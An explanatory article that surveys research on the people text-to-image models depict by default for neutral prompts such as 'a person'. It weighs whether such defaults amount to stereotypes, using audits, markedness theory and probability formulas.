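# Default depictions of people in text-to-image models: whether a "neutral" image is itself a stereotype

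## Image generators and the details a prompt leaves out

A text-to-image model is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL-E and the image tools in ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini image models. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

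Researchers call a prompt neutral if it asks for a person without stating gender, race, age, nationality or any other identity. The model must still depict a particular person, and over many attempts it tends to depict the same kind of person, which is its default. Researchers agree that such defaults exist but disagree about whether they are stereotypes, some other bias, sensible guesses, or a sign that no picture of a person could have been neutral.

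### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which make images by removing noise. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) explains that, in training, an algorithm repeatedly adds a little random noise to every pixel of a picture until only static remains. A neural network, which is a program with many adjustable numbers, receives the noisy versions and learns to predict how each one looked a step earlier. Once it does this reliably, it can start from fresh static and remove the noise step by step to produce a new image that resembles the training images.

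A text encoder, usually a separate network trained beforehand, turns the prompt into lists of numbers. One common encoder, CLIP, learned from pairs of images and texts to give a picture and its matching text similar numbers. The denoising network uses the encoded prompt at every step to steer the emerging picture toward the words.

Holderrieth and Erives (2026), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, course notes from MIT, give the recipe in its simplest form, a close relative of diffusion called a flow model. Write *x* for the current state of the picture, *y* for the encoded prompt and *h* for the size of a step. At each time *t* the network computes a direction *u*, and the program moves the picture a little way along it:

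*x*(*t* + *h*) = *x*(*t*) + *h* · *u*(*x*(*t*), *t*, *y*)

The process runs from *t* = 0, pure noise, to *t* = 1, the finished image. Stable Diffusion 3 does this in 50 steps. It works on a compressed version of the image because a colour picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels contains about three million numbers. A decoder then expands the result into pixels.

In this recipe, only the starting noise is random, so repeating a prompt with the same noise gives the same picture, and changing the noise changes it. (Diffusion models proper can also add more noise during generation.) When someone types "a photo of a person" and a man appears, that detail comes from the starting noise and what the network had learned, since the prompt didn't specify a man.

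Holderrieth and Erives point out that many images can fit a request for a dog, some better than others, with no single best one. They therefore use a probability distribution, *p*(*x* | *y*), which assigns each image *x* a likelihood given the prompt *y*. Generating an image means drawing one at random from that distribution. If a model is given the prompt "a photo of a person" many times, the share of its images that show a woman approaches the total probability of all such images. A default is a property of this distribution, so a single picture cannot reveal it.

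Audits repeat the same prompt many times because the image changes with the random start. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran four short neutral prompts 400 times each on two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, without fixing the random starts. For "a person, photorealistic", the OpenAI model produced a man in 63.7% of runs. With 400 runs, the margin of error on that figure is about five percentage points either way. With ten runs it would be about thirty, too wide to distinguish the result from an even split, and ordinary users often run a prompt only once.

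An image model trains on images paired with text, and developers may collect many of those images from the internet. At best, the model learns which pictures tend to accompany words like "a person", rather than how people are distributed in the world. Most systems then alter the learned distribution through classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that pushes the image harder toward the prompt but usually reduces variety. Generative adversarial networks, the leading method before diffusion, could end up producing only a fraction of the variety in their training data, so a network trained on many animals might draw only dogs. According to Quanta Magazine, diffusion models do not have this problem, so if one keeps drawing the same sort of person, the cause is probably something else.

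Not every current generator is a pure diffusion model. Heise's *Image generator from GPT-4o* cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o makes images with an autoregressive model, which builds each piece of its output based on the pieces before it. Such a model normally samples from a learned distribution too, so the point about defaults also applies to it.

### What the words leave open

A prompt is underspecified when it leaves out details that the image must show. The term comes from linguistics, and Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) applied it to image generators in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. They argue that descriptions and pictures are both incomplete, but leave out different things. The caption of a portrait of Michelle Obama can include her birth in Chicago in 1964, which the picture doesn't show, and omit how she is sitting and where she is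 looking, which it does.

The prompt "a photo of a person" does not specify gender, skin colour or age. A stick figure could also leave these open, but a model generating a photorealistic face has to supply them, because the skin will have some colour, the features will look young or old, and viewers will read the face as a man's, a woman's or something in between.

An image generator must also supply the clothing, lighting, camera angle and background that the prompt leaves out. Hutchinson and colleagues use the phrase "unmarked defaults" for details that writers leave unstated because everyone takes them for granted, for example that people in pictures normally wear clothes. Other missing details depend on where the scene is set. Breakfast varies between cultures, and in "a man counting money in a car" the country determines the look of the banknotes and the side of the steering wheel.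 When a prompt omits such details, a model is "likely to revert to correlations in its training data", which the researchers see as a stereotyping risk. They suggest that "a boss addressing workers" might well produce a masculine boss.

An image generator has to fill in the details a prompt leaves out. People often dispute its choices about which people appear, though they rarely object to its choice of details such as the light source.

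Wording that leaves gender open may still affect the gender a model depicts. Balestri chose "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone" because people treat them as interchangeable, but the OpenAI model drew men in 99.2% of images for "a human being" and only 27.5% for "someone". The Google model drew mostly women for all four. Any claim about a model's default person therefore depends partly on which neutral prompt was used.

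### Two kinds of default

Balestri's audit of 3,200 images from a Google model and an OpenAI model clearly shows a default person. Face-analysis software classified 96.4% of the people as white, and the typical figure was a young adult. The usual gender differed by model, with women making up 93.7% of the people in the Google model's images and men making up 70.6% in the OpenAI model's.

A default image of a group is what a model draws when the prompt names only the group, such as "an Indian person". *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, a Stanford University policy brief by Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023), reports a close example, though its prompts also mention a car. Stable Diffusion drew a shiny new car when asked for an American man with his car, and a dilapidated one when the man was Iraqi or Ethiopian. Only the nationality changed between prompts, so the car's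 condition came from the model.

The debate often conflates two different faults. When a prompt doesn't specify a group, the model may depict mostly one group. When a prompt does name a group, the model may add a stereotyped attribute that the prompt didn't mention. A model could have either fault without the other. For example, it could draw men and women of every skin colour for "a person" and still show every Iraqi with a wrecked car.

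Many studies fall between the two, using prompts that name an occupation or a trait but no demographic group, such as "a software developer" or "an attractive person". Bianchi and colleagues reasonably call such prompts "seemingly neutral", but a job title already carries associations that the bare word "person" may lack. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases, listing the response to "a person" or "a face" under "default generation" and the response to job titles under "occupational association". Much of the evidence that people cite about neutral prompts comes from prompts that name a job. Of the 32 papers on gender bias in the survey, 23 looked at occupations, and only eight are listed under default generation.

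The test set *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) uses "neutral" in another sense. Its prompts come in threes: one describes a stereotype, one describes its opposite, and a neutral one keeps the same subject but avoids strong cues toward either. Neutral here means midway between two named alternatives, which is different from leaving the person unspecified. The subtitle also includes the phrase "Stereotyped Defaults", which assumes that the defaults are stereotyped, a point other researchers dispute.

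### Stereotype, under-representation, markedness

A stereotype is a generalised association between a social group and an attribute, such as women and nursing, or Iraqis and poverty. It can be flattering or insulting, and a person can hold it while knowing of exceptions. The dispute is over whether the word also covers the person a model depicts by default when the prompt names no group.

A group is under-represented when it appears less often in a model's outputs than a stated reference share. In Balestri's audit, women made up 29.4% of the people the OpenAI model depicted, which is under-representation if the reference is one half. A different reference may change that conclusion, so a claim of under-representation is incomplete without one.

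Markedness is the tendency to leave a category unnamed when it is treated as the norm and to name the others as exceptions. For example, English speakers say "male nurse" but seldom "female nurse". Balestri cites research by Wolfe and Caliskan in which CLIP was more likely to label white and male faces simply "person", while it labeled others by race or gender.

All the figures on gender, race and age record how a generated person looks to software or to a human annotator, because that person has no identity to report. Balestri used an automatic classifier that recognises only two genders, and treated its labels as consistent proxies rather than true identities. Such simplification is common. Wan and colleagues found that only six of the 36 papers they surveyed went beyond two genders.

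The results also depend on the measure used. The classifier labelled nearly the same share of people white for both models, yet for the prompt "a person" the Google model's skin tones averaged more than 1.6 points darker on the ten-point Monk scale. Make-up may explain some of that gap. Balestri noticed that the models often added blush to women's cheeks, and it was measured as skin. Below, "a woman" or "a white man" in a generated image means a figure that a person or a classifier labelled as one.

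### What divides the four positions

Some argue that the default person is itself a stereotype, because a model that keeps producing the same sort of person for the prompt "a person" ties being a person to being, say, white and young. Balestri leans this way, calling such an image "a normative statement" about who counts as the default. Others agree that the skew is a bias, since some groups appear too rarely, but use "stereotype" only for images that attach an attribute to a group. A third view is that a typical-looking person is a reasonable guess when the user has left the choice open, and that anyone who wants a different person can ask for one. A fourth is that no single image could be neutral, because every photorealistic face shows some gender, skin colour and age.

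The dispute is partly about words, but several factual questions bear on it. The "reasonable guess" defence works only if the default is typical of something, so it matters whether the default matches the world's population, the training images or neither. The defence also assumes that users can get a different kind of person by asking, which depends on how models handle requests that go against their defaults. How models depict named groups bears on the distinction between stereotypes and skewed defaults, which is less useful in practice if both have the same causes and remedies.

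Bianchi and colleagues base much of their concern on psychological research which found that repeated exposure to stereotypical images hardens social categories in viewers' minds. Whether a long run of similar-looking default faces has a comparable effect needs separate evidence. The answer would not affect the claim that no single picture can be neutral, but that claim concerns one picture at a time. Developers still have to decide what distribution of depictions a model should produce across millions of pictures.

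## The view that the default person is a stereotype

Some researchers apply the word "stereotype" to the default person itself. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, write of "the stereotype of 'person'" in Stable Diffusion. The double equals sign in their title is programmers' notation for checking whether two things are the same. The reasoning behind the phrase has four steps:

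1. The prompt uses a word that covers every human being, and the model draws mostly one kind.
2. Drawing one kind for a word that covers everyone presents that kind as the standard human and everyone else as a variation.
3. Nobody names the standard, so people looking at the pictures don't notice that anything was chosen. They just see "a person".
4. A stereotype links a social group to an attribute. Here the group is, for example, white men, and the attribute is being an ordinary human. The default person is therefore a stereotype of personhood.

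Counting pictures can show what a model draws, but the claim about a standard human needs more support, because something can be common without being the standard. In a bag of mostly red marbles, nobody thinks of a blue one as a deviation. People who hold this view support the claim by pointing to markedness, the habit of naming only the exceptions.

### Where the idea of an unmarked norm comes from

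Markedness began as an idea about speech sounds. The linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy described pairs of sounds in which one has a feature, the mark, that the other lacks. Roman Jakobson extended the idea to meaning and, as Bybee (2010) recounts, came to see the same lopsided pairs throughout language and culture. An unmarked word often has both a general and a specific meaning. "Lion" can mean any lion or a male one, but "lioness" can only mean a female. On the view that defaults are stereotypes, "person" works like "lion" because it covers everybody but in practice also means some people in particular.

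In *Marked and unmarked*, Waugh (1982) called the relation between marked and unmarked terms "a choice between unequals" and argued that students of signs should model it on meaning rather than on sounds. She also applied it to social categories. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues (2023) credit her with observing that masculinity tends to be the unmarked gender, and that American texts typically leave out a white person's race but often state anyone else's.

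Brekhus (1998) argued in *Sociology of the unmarked* that American sociologists give most of their attention to what is politically salient or uncommon, although the unmarked makes up the vast majority of social life. In a note for Rutgers University's *All Alumni* page, he describes marked identities as socially "specialized" and unmarked ones as socially "generic". A user who writes a neutral prompt is asking for something generic in this sense. Clark describes a similar gap in elite rhetorical inquiry, Clark's name for a style of debate in which speakers leave an "underspecified center". Listeners fill it with whiteness and a dominant kind of masculinity, based on their assumptions about who is normal in North America.

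Cheryan and Markus (2020) apply the idea to institutions in *Masculine Defaults*. They define a culture as having masculine defaults when it values or rewards characteristics associated with the male gender role, or regards them as standard, normal, neutral or necessary. This fits the claim that an unstated norm can do harm. But they wanted to explain why some occupations have few women, and they call these defaults a "form of cultural bias", a broader term than "stereotype".

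Linguists use the term "markedness" in different senses, and Haspelmath's *Against markedness* lists twelve. In Joseph Greenberg's older account, the forms people use most become the unmarked ones. If "unmarked" only means "common", calling the default person unmarked just repeats that the model draws it often, and doesn't support the claim about a standard human. The argument depends on the social sense, in which the unmarked group also has higher standing. Cheng and colleagues use the word in this sense and explicitly tie it to power.

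When researchers had GPT models write descriptions of imaginary people, the descriptions of marked groups contained distinctive words tied to stereotypes, while those of unmarked groups used neutral words. This is a difficulty for the view that the default person is a stereotype, because it suggests that only the marked groups are stereotyped. A defender of the view can reply that one group can only look special if another looks ordinary. That reply makes the default part of how stereotyping works, but not quite a stereotype itself.

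*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) applies the framework to prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the user's prompt before the image is made. The paper treats the rewritten version of an English prompt that names no country as the unmarked default, and scores each culture by how much more the rewriter elaborates when the prompt names that culture.

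### Which faces pass as simply "a person"

The first measurements came from CLIP. The list of numbers that it gives each picture or text works like an arrow pointing in some direction. The match between two arrows *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and a score of 0 that they are at right angles.

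Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, used this score on 86,744 photographs from FairFace, a collection that is nearly balanced across seven racial and ethnic groups. They scored each photograph against the label "a photo of a person" and against seven labels that named a race or ethnicity, such as "a photo of a Black person". A photograph counted as unmarked for race if the bare label scored higher than all seven. It didn't matter whether CLIP would have picked the right race. For a group of *N* photographs, the measure is:

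unmarked share = (photographs where "person" outscores every specific label) / *N*

The unmarked share was 47.9% for white people, under 17% for people from the Middle East, and 5% or less for each of the other five groups. In the same test with two gender labels, 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women were unmarked. With age labels, the share was 57.9% for people in their thirties, 6.7% for those over 70, and below 1% for children under ten. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that in CLIP, being white, male and between 20 and 59 is "more central to the concept of 'person'".

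The race figures support that conclusion better than the gender figures do. A gender label beat the bare label for nearly three in four men, so most men were marked for gender too, though less often than women. In one reversal of this pattern, Black women aged 50 and over were unmarked for gender more often than white men of the same age.

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) repeated the measurement with the same version of CLIP on three sets of faces. They used only the adults from FairFace and UTKFace, which are sets of real photographs. The third set, CausalFace, contains synthetic faces that differ in controlled ways. Their test was slightly easier to pass because the bare label only had to score higher than the label for the person's own group.

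| Unmarked share | Wolfe and Caliskan, FairFace | Hausladen and colleagues, FairFace | UTKFace | CausalFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 47.9% | 54.1% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Black | 5.0% or less | 3.9% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Asian | under 1.5% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.05% |
| Men | 26.7% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 2.9% |
| Women | 15.2% | 0.0% | 11.6% | 6.6% |

The white default appears in every column by a wide margin, but the male default appears in UTKFace, reverses in CausalFace, and disappears in FairFace, where Wolfe and Caliskan had found it. Leaving out the children can't explain this, because in the original study 8.5% of women in their thirties were unmarked for gender, well above zero. The wording of the labels may be responsible, as Wolfe and Caliskan had warned that other prompts might change their results.

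Both studies start with a photograph and look for the label that fits it, whereas an image generator starts with words. A photograph of a white man might fit "person" well even if the word "person" would not lead a generator to produce a white man. Hausladen and colleagues also measured how closely each group's synthetic faces matched "a photo of a person" with no competing label. Asian women's faces were closest and Black men's were furthest. If CLIP represented "person" simply as a white man, white men's faces should have been closest. White faces differ from the others in that adding "white" to the label improves the match only slightly, as one would expect if caption writers seldom use the word.

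Captions could nevertheless produce a white default in a generator. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half the people in a training set are white, and that captions mention race for 10% of the white people and 60% of the others. Out of 100 pictures of one person each, 45 white people and 20 others then have a caption with the bare word "person". If a model learns what "person" looks like from those 65 pictures, 69% of its examples are white people. So if the markedness argument is right, the default should be more skewed than the training pictures as a whole, which wouldn't follow from frequency alone. This mechanism fits Wolfe and Caliskan's explanation that CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images on the English-language internet, reflects the habits of the society that wrote the captions.

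Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, found that language-and-image models make a similar unspoken link between nationality and race, equating being American with being white. Balestri notes that, as a result, generators guided by CLIP could lighten the skin of a Black person in the starting image when the prompt mentioned a national identity.

### Comparing "a person" with everyone else

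Ghosh and Caliskan tested the generator itself by running Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 136 prompts, with 50 images for each (6,800 in all). The base prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person". Three more specified a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender. The other 132 combined each of these four wordings with the name of one of six continents or 27 countries. Each image began from a different random starting point, as in ordinary use.

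To compare two prompts, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each of the 2,500 possible pairs of images and averaged the results. Images of "a person" scored 0.64 against images of "a man", 0.59 against "a woman" and 0.41 against "a person of nonbinary gender". Among continents, the closest match was "a person from Europe" at 0.71, followed by North America at 0.68, Oceania at 0.64, Latin America at 0.49, Asia at 0.43 and Africa at 0.41. The abstract reverses the order of Asia and Africa, but the full table and a University of Washington (2023) news release match the order given here, and the difference is too small to affect the conclusion. Among countries, the United States scored highest at 0.77 and Papua New Guinea lowest at 0.31.

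Ghosh and Caliskan found the same kind of default within Oceania. Images of "a person from Oceania" were much more similar to those of Australians (0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74) than to those of Papua New Guineans (0.31), although Papua New Guinea is the region's second most populous country. The researchers see this as erasing Indigenous people.

They found another pattern by accident, when Stable Diffusion blacked out some of its own pictures of women as unsafe. A detector of sexualised images gave women from Venezuela an average "sexy" score of 0.77, compared with 0.39 for India, 0.16 for the United Kingdom and 0.13 for Japan. The exact figures may not be reliable, because the paper describes the scores as probabilities over five categories, which can't total more than 1, yet the averages for "sexy" and "neutral" add up to 1.24 for women from Colombia. These prompts also name a group,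 so the results aren't direct evidence of how the model depicts a "person" when no group is named.

For the bare word "person", the geographical result is much stronger than the gender result. The gap between Europe and Africa is 0.30, and the researchers saw light-skinned faces in the images for "a person" and dark-skinned faces in those for the lowest-scoring countries. The gap between "man" and "woman" is only 0.05. When the researchers had people sort pairs of images into five grades of similarity, the line between "very similar" and "somewhat similar" fell at 0.63, which narrowly puts "man" and "woman" in different grades.

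A cosine similarity is also not a share of images. Suppose that two pictures of the same gender have an average similarity of *a*, that a man's and a woman's picture have an average similarity of *b*, and that a share *p* of the "person" images show men while the rest show women. The average similarity to "man" is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, the similarity to "woman" is *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*, and the gap between them is:

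gap = (2*p* − 1)(*a* − *b*)

With a gap of 0.05, every "person" image would show a man if *a* − *b* were 0.05, but only 60% would if *a* − *b* were 0.25. Ghosh and Caliskan compared "person" with each gender but not "man" with "woman", so their scores are consistent with anything from a slight majority of men to all men. Counting the men and women in the images would have shown the proportion, but they chose not to sort faces by gender because they didn't want to misgender anyone from their looks. That choice is defensible, but it means the word "man" in their title is based on a difference of 0.05. Balestri's 2026 audit, in which a Google model drew mostly women, makes it even harder to defend the claim that models in general default to men.

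The title also combines two separate results. "A person" was closest to "a man" among the genders and to Europe among the continents, but the researchers never compared "a person" directly with "a man from Europe".

Another problem is that the skew Ghosh and Caliskan found might come from CLIP, the model they used to measure it, which has known biases. They reply that Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP to make pictures, so a bias that comes from CLIP is also a bias of Stable Diffusion. This only partly works, since Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt, while the comparison depends on how CLIP handles finished images. Their better reply is that human judgements of similarity agreed closely with CLIP's scores, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

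Wolfe and Caliskan's earlier work also helps defend Ghosh and Caliskan's result. It found that CLIP rates two photographs of women as more alike than two of men (0.592 against 0.566), and two photographs of white people as less alike than two from any other group. If the "person" images were an even mix, those tendencies would raise the scores for women and for people outside Europe. Ghosh and Caliskan found the opposite, so these tendencies can't have produced their result, provided that CLIP treats generated faces the way it treats photographs.

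Some entries in their tables remain odd. Images of "a person from Papua New Guinea" scored 0.31 against "a man from Papua New Guinea", no higher than against plain "a person", though one would expect two prompts about the same country to give similar faces. The comparison images are also the model's own pictures of each group, so a low score for "a person from Ethiopia" may reflect clothing or background as well as the face.

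Ghosh told the University of Washington's news office that much of the model's association between "person" and "man" comes from the "societal interchangeability of those terms over generations". As with "lion" and "lioness", English speakers long used the male term, "man", for humans in general, and a model trained on their captions could have learned this usage.

### Why "a person stealing" is an easier case

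Pictures with no people in them give some support to the claim that a standard goes unnoticed. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to make 100 pictures each of ordinary household things, first with no location in the prompt and then with "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa" added. Measured with CLIP, 99% of the front doors and 96% of the kitchens with no location were closest to the North American versions. The researchers call this a "view from nowhere", meaning a particular perspective that passes for neutral. Few Americans would notice that such a door looks American. But nobody would ordinarily say that the model has a stereotype about doors, so a default can be narrow and go unnoticed without being a stereotype in the usual sense.

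Bianchi and colleagues mostly tested descriptions of people rather than the word "person" alone. They put ten descriptions that named no race, gender or nationality into the prompt "A photo of the face of…" and generated 100 images for each. For "an attractive person", the model produced faces close to the "White ideal", an older phrase the researchers borrowed, with features such as blue eyes, pale skin or long straight hair. "A person cleaning" produced only faces with stereotypically feminine features. "A poor person" and "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned faces with features that Americans stereotypically associate with Black people, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. These findings are the researchers' interpretations of the images, not counts, though they chose the printed examples at random.

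The images generated for "a person stealing" fit the definition of a stereotype because they unjustly link a social group, Black people, with an attribute, theft. The association long predates image generators, and Bianchi and colleagues cite research linking such images to fear of Black men and support for violence against them. A general skew toward light-skinned faces can't explain the result, because it would have made the thief light-skinned too, so something about stealing changed who appeared.

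The prompt "a person" specifies only that the subject is human, which is true of everyone. To call the resulting image a stereotype, we have to treat the attribute as being a *typical* human and say that the model gives it to some groups more than to others. The pictures of thieves offer some support for that reading. If a model draws light-skinned people when the prompt says only "person" and dark-skinned people when it mentions theft, then it associates light skin with being unremarkable and dark skin with something bad. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it combines two studies with differently worded prompts. It also makes the charge against the default person depend on what the same model draws for other prompts. A model that drew mostly white people for "a person", "a person stealing" and every other prompt would have the same default, but the comparison would no longer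 be evidence that it treats white people as more typical.

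## The view that a skewed default is a bias but not a stereotype

If a model draws mostly white people whatever the prompt, other people rarely appear in its pictures. That is a fault, but the pictures need not link any group with a particular trait. Some researchers therefore treat a skewed default as a bias separate from stereotyping, though not necessarily milder.

*Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (Ferreira, 2024) describes two opposite problems. An image generator can repeat harmful stereotypes about a group. It can also treat a dominant group as the unspoken default and everyone else as an exception, which leaves people out of scenes where they belong. AI researchers have paid less attention to the second problem. Ferreira and colleagues had earlier called it exnomination, a term from the French critic Roland Barthes. He thought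 that a ruling class benefits from going unnamed and passing for humanity in general.

Other researchers make the distinction in plainer terms. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), an audit of 15,300 DALL-E 2 images of people in 153 occupations, separates representational from presentational gender bias. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) describe representational bias as showing women and minorities less often than they occur in society, and presentational bias as showing them in stereotypical ways. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, likewise list "representation bias" and "stereotyping bias" as different types.

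### The all-white courtroom

Ferreira wanted to know whether long, detailed prompts reveal more about a model than short ones. ChatGPT-4o was instructed to write stories of three to five sentences about a pastor, a judge, a poet or a rapper, leaving out names and demographic information. For each occupation, ten stories had a neutral tone and ten a slightly negative one. ChatGPT then turned each story into a prompt for the image generator DALL-E 3, which made 80 pictures. Ferreira recorded the apparent gender and race of the main figure, and whether any women or non-white people appeared in the background.

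| Occupation (20 images each) | Main figure male | Main figure white | Women in background | Non-white people in background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastor | 20 | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Judge | 20 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Poet | 16 | 19 | 16 | 5 |
| Rapper | 20 | 13 | 15 | 11 |

The tone of the story made little difference. In the courtroom scenes, the judges and the people on trial were all white. The pictures avoided the stereotype of a white judge sentencing a non-white criminal by leaving non-white people out, which Ferreira calls "swapping one problem for another".

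The only non-white poet appeared in a story set at a "cultural festival", which DALL-E 3 seems to have drawn as an Indian performance. Ferreira suggests that the model draws people from the dominant group unless something in the scene marks it as belonging to another group. The stories about pastors mentioned radio broadcasts and a community garden, but not civil rights or serving the poor, which Americans might associate with Black churches. On this account, skewed defaults and stereotypes are different faults that both come from social marking.

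This was a small exploratory study with a single coder. Even if only 86% of the judges the system draws were white men, a batch of twenty would all be white men about 5% of the time. OpenAI had also built in measures to vary the people in its images, and Ferreira suspects that the long prompts got around them, so the results may not generalize to shorter ones. Every prompt also named an occupation, so the study didn't test the default person directly.

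Ferreira also doubts that anyone can define the second problem as a distance from the correct mix of people. A "technology conference" has no correct mix until the prompt says where it takes place, since a conference in Nairobi will draw a different crowd from one in Silicon Valley. For Ferreira, the problem is the pattern of who appears by default and who appears only when the scene requires them. This view is close to the markedness argument, though Ferreira still distinguishes the default from a stereotype.

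### Two probabilities

The distinction becomes clearer when written as probabilities. A skewed default concerns the chance that a person in the picture belongs to some group, given a neutral prompt:

*P*(group | "a person")

A stereotype concerns the chance that the person has some attribute, given the group, compared with the same chance for other groups:

*P*(attribute | group) compared with *P*(attribute | other groups)

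Take two invented models, and have each draw 100 pictures of "a person". Everyone in the pictures belongs to group A or group B.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of group A | 90 | 50 |
| Pictures of group B | 10 | 50 |
| Group A shown as poor | 9 of 90 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Group B shown as poor | 1 of 10 (10%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

Suppose also that Model 1 gives both groups the same range of clothes, settings and moods. It then has a skewed default but no group stereotype, while Model 2 has an even default but a severe stereotype of group B. An auditor who only counted faces would approve Model 2. Increasing the number of group B pictures would help Model 1, but in Model 2 it would only add more pictures of poor people from group B.

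Model 1 drew only ten people from group B, so an auditor couldn't learn much from the one who looked poor. To measure stereotypes in a model with a strong default, the auditor has to name the rarer group in the prompt.

The comparison with other groups matters because an attribute that everyone shares doesn't distinguish anybody. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, put this into a formula. They are economists who built on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and their idea is that people picture a group by the features that set it apart. For a type *t* (such as "elderly"), a group *G* and a comparison group −*G*, they define representativeness as:

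*R* = *P*(*t* | *G*) / *P*(*t* | −*G*)

Americans think of Floridians as elderly, although only about 17% of Floridians are over 65 and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. The over-65s come to mind because their share of Florida's population is the highest of any age bracket relative to its share in the rest of the country. Similarly, people picture the Irish with red hair because it is rarer elsewhere, although only about 10% of the Irish have it.

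In the theory, people then give too much weight to whatever is distinctive, so a stereotype in this sense starts from a real difference between groups and exaggerates it. One version multiplies each true probability by *R* raised to a power θ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the true poverty rate is 20% in group B and 10% in group A. Someone with θ = 0 knows the true rates. Someone with θ = 1 believes that 36% of group B are poor, and someone with θ = 2 believes that 56% are.

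In the two invented models, the representativeness of poverty for group B is 0.10/0.10 = 1 in Model 1 and 0.90/0.10 = 9 in Model 2. The formula doesn't include how many pictures show each group, so a skewed default can't raise the ratio by itself. "A person" also can't be the stereotyped group, because the formula needs a comparison group and no people are left to form one. Bordalo and colleagues were modelling human memory, and they tested their theory on people's beliefs rather than on pictures. Still, their ratio is a precise way to describe the link between group B and poverty that appears only in Model 2.

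### Prompts that name an occupation

The prompt "a nurse" falls between the two cases. An auditor measures *P*(woman | "a nurse") by counting faces, as with "a person", but this prompt contains an attribute, so the result links a group to a role.

Wan and colleagues' survey separates default generation from occupational association. It also has a category for traits and interests, such as "intelligent", and one for objects, such as ties for men and handbags for women. The object category comes closest to *P*(attribute | group). Wan and colleagues call a feminine hairdresser and a masculine manager gender stereotypes, but they don't use the word "stereotype" when defining default generation. They also warn that their categories overlap, and several papers appear under more than one. Among the papers on skin tone, seven are listed under default generation and eight under occupational association.

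A lopsided result for a job can come from the default, from a stereotype about the job, or from both. Bayes' rule, which relates a probability to its reverse, shows how to separate them:

*P*(judge | man) / *P*(judge | woman) = [*P*(man | judge) / *P*(woman | judge)] ÷ [*P*(man) / *P*(woman)]

An image generator has no workforce to supply the last ratio, so the auditor must choose a baseline, and the model's response to "a person" is a natural one. Suppose that a model draws men in 80% of pictures of "a judge", which is odds of 4 to 1. If it does the same for "a person", the result is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the word "judge" has not changed the share of men. If it draws men in only half of the pictures of "a person", the result is 4 ÷ 1 = 4, and the model does associate judges with men.

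Ferreira's study has no such baseline, so the twenty male judges could be due to either. Comparing jobs is more informative. Seven of the 20 rappers were non-white and none of the 20 pastors were, a gap that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The system therefore seems to associate rapping with non-white people, despite its general skew toward white people.

The same check helps to interpret *Draw an Ugly Person* (Kwon and Yun, 2025), which generated 624 images with four AI models and found that the models disproportionately linked ugliness to old white men. Kwon and Yun suspect that attempts to avoid insulting marginalised groups shifted the insult to the majority. But if those models drew white men for most prompts anyway, the ugly figures could be white and male simply by default. Their age is harder to explain this way if the models also draw young people by default, as Balestri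 found two commercial models do.

### Measuring the two faults separately

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, turned a similar distinction into a test. They call it "ignorance" when a model draws the same dominant group whatever the context, and "discrimination" when it links favourable ideas to privileged groups and unfavourable ones to marginalised groups. They expect these to have different causes. If a model was trained on few pictures of a group, it should draw that group rarely in every context, and more varied data should help. If it has learned to connect a group with poverty, developers need to break that connection.

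The test uses pairs of opposites such as "rich" and "poor". Let *p* and *q* be the shares of some group in a model's pictures for the favourable and the unfavourable word, and let *p*′ and *q*′ be the reference shares, which for general traits come from world population figures. The score starts at 0.5, and each pair moves it by an amount proportional to:

(*p* − *p*′)² + (*q* − *q*′)²

The score moves down toward ignorance if the group is too common for both words or too rare for both, and up toward discrimination if it is too common for one and too rare for the other.

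All eight open models that Luo and colleagues tested, including several versions of Stable Diffusion, scored between 0.62 and 0.66. Three methods for reducing bias lowered one model's score from 0.64 to between 0.56 and 0.58, so it still leaned toward discrimination. Luo and colleagues conclude that a shortage of pictures of some groups can't be the whole explanation, because the models changed whom they drew depending on whether the prompt was flattering.

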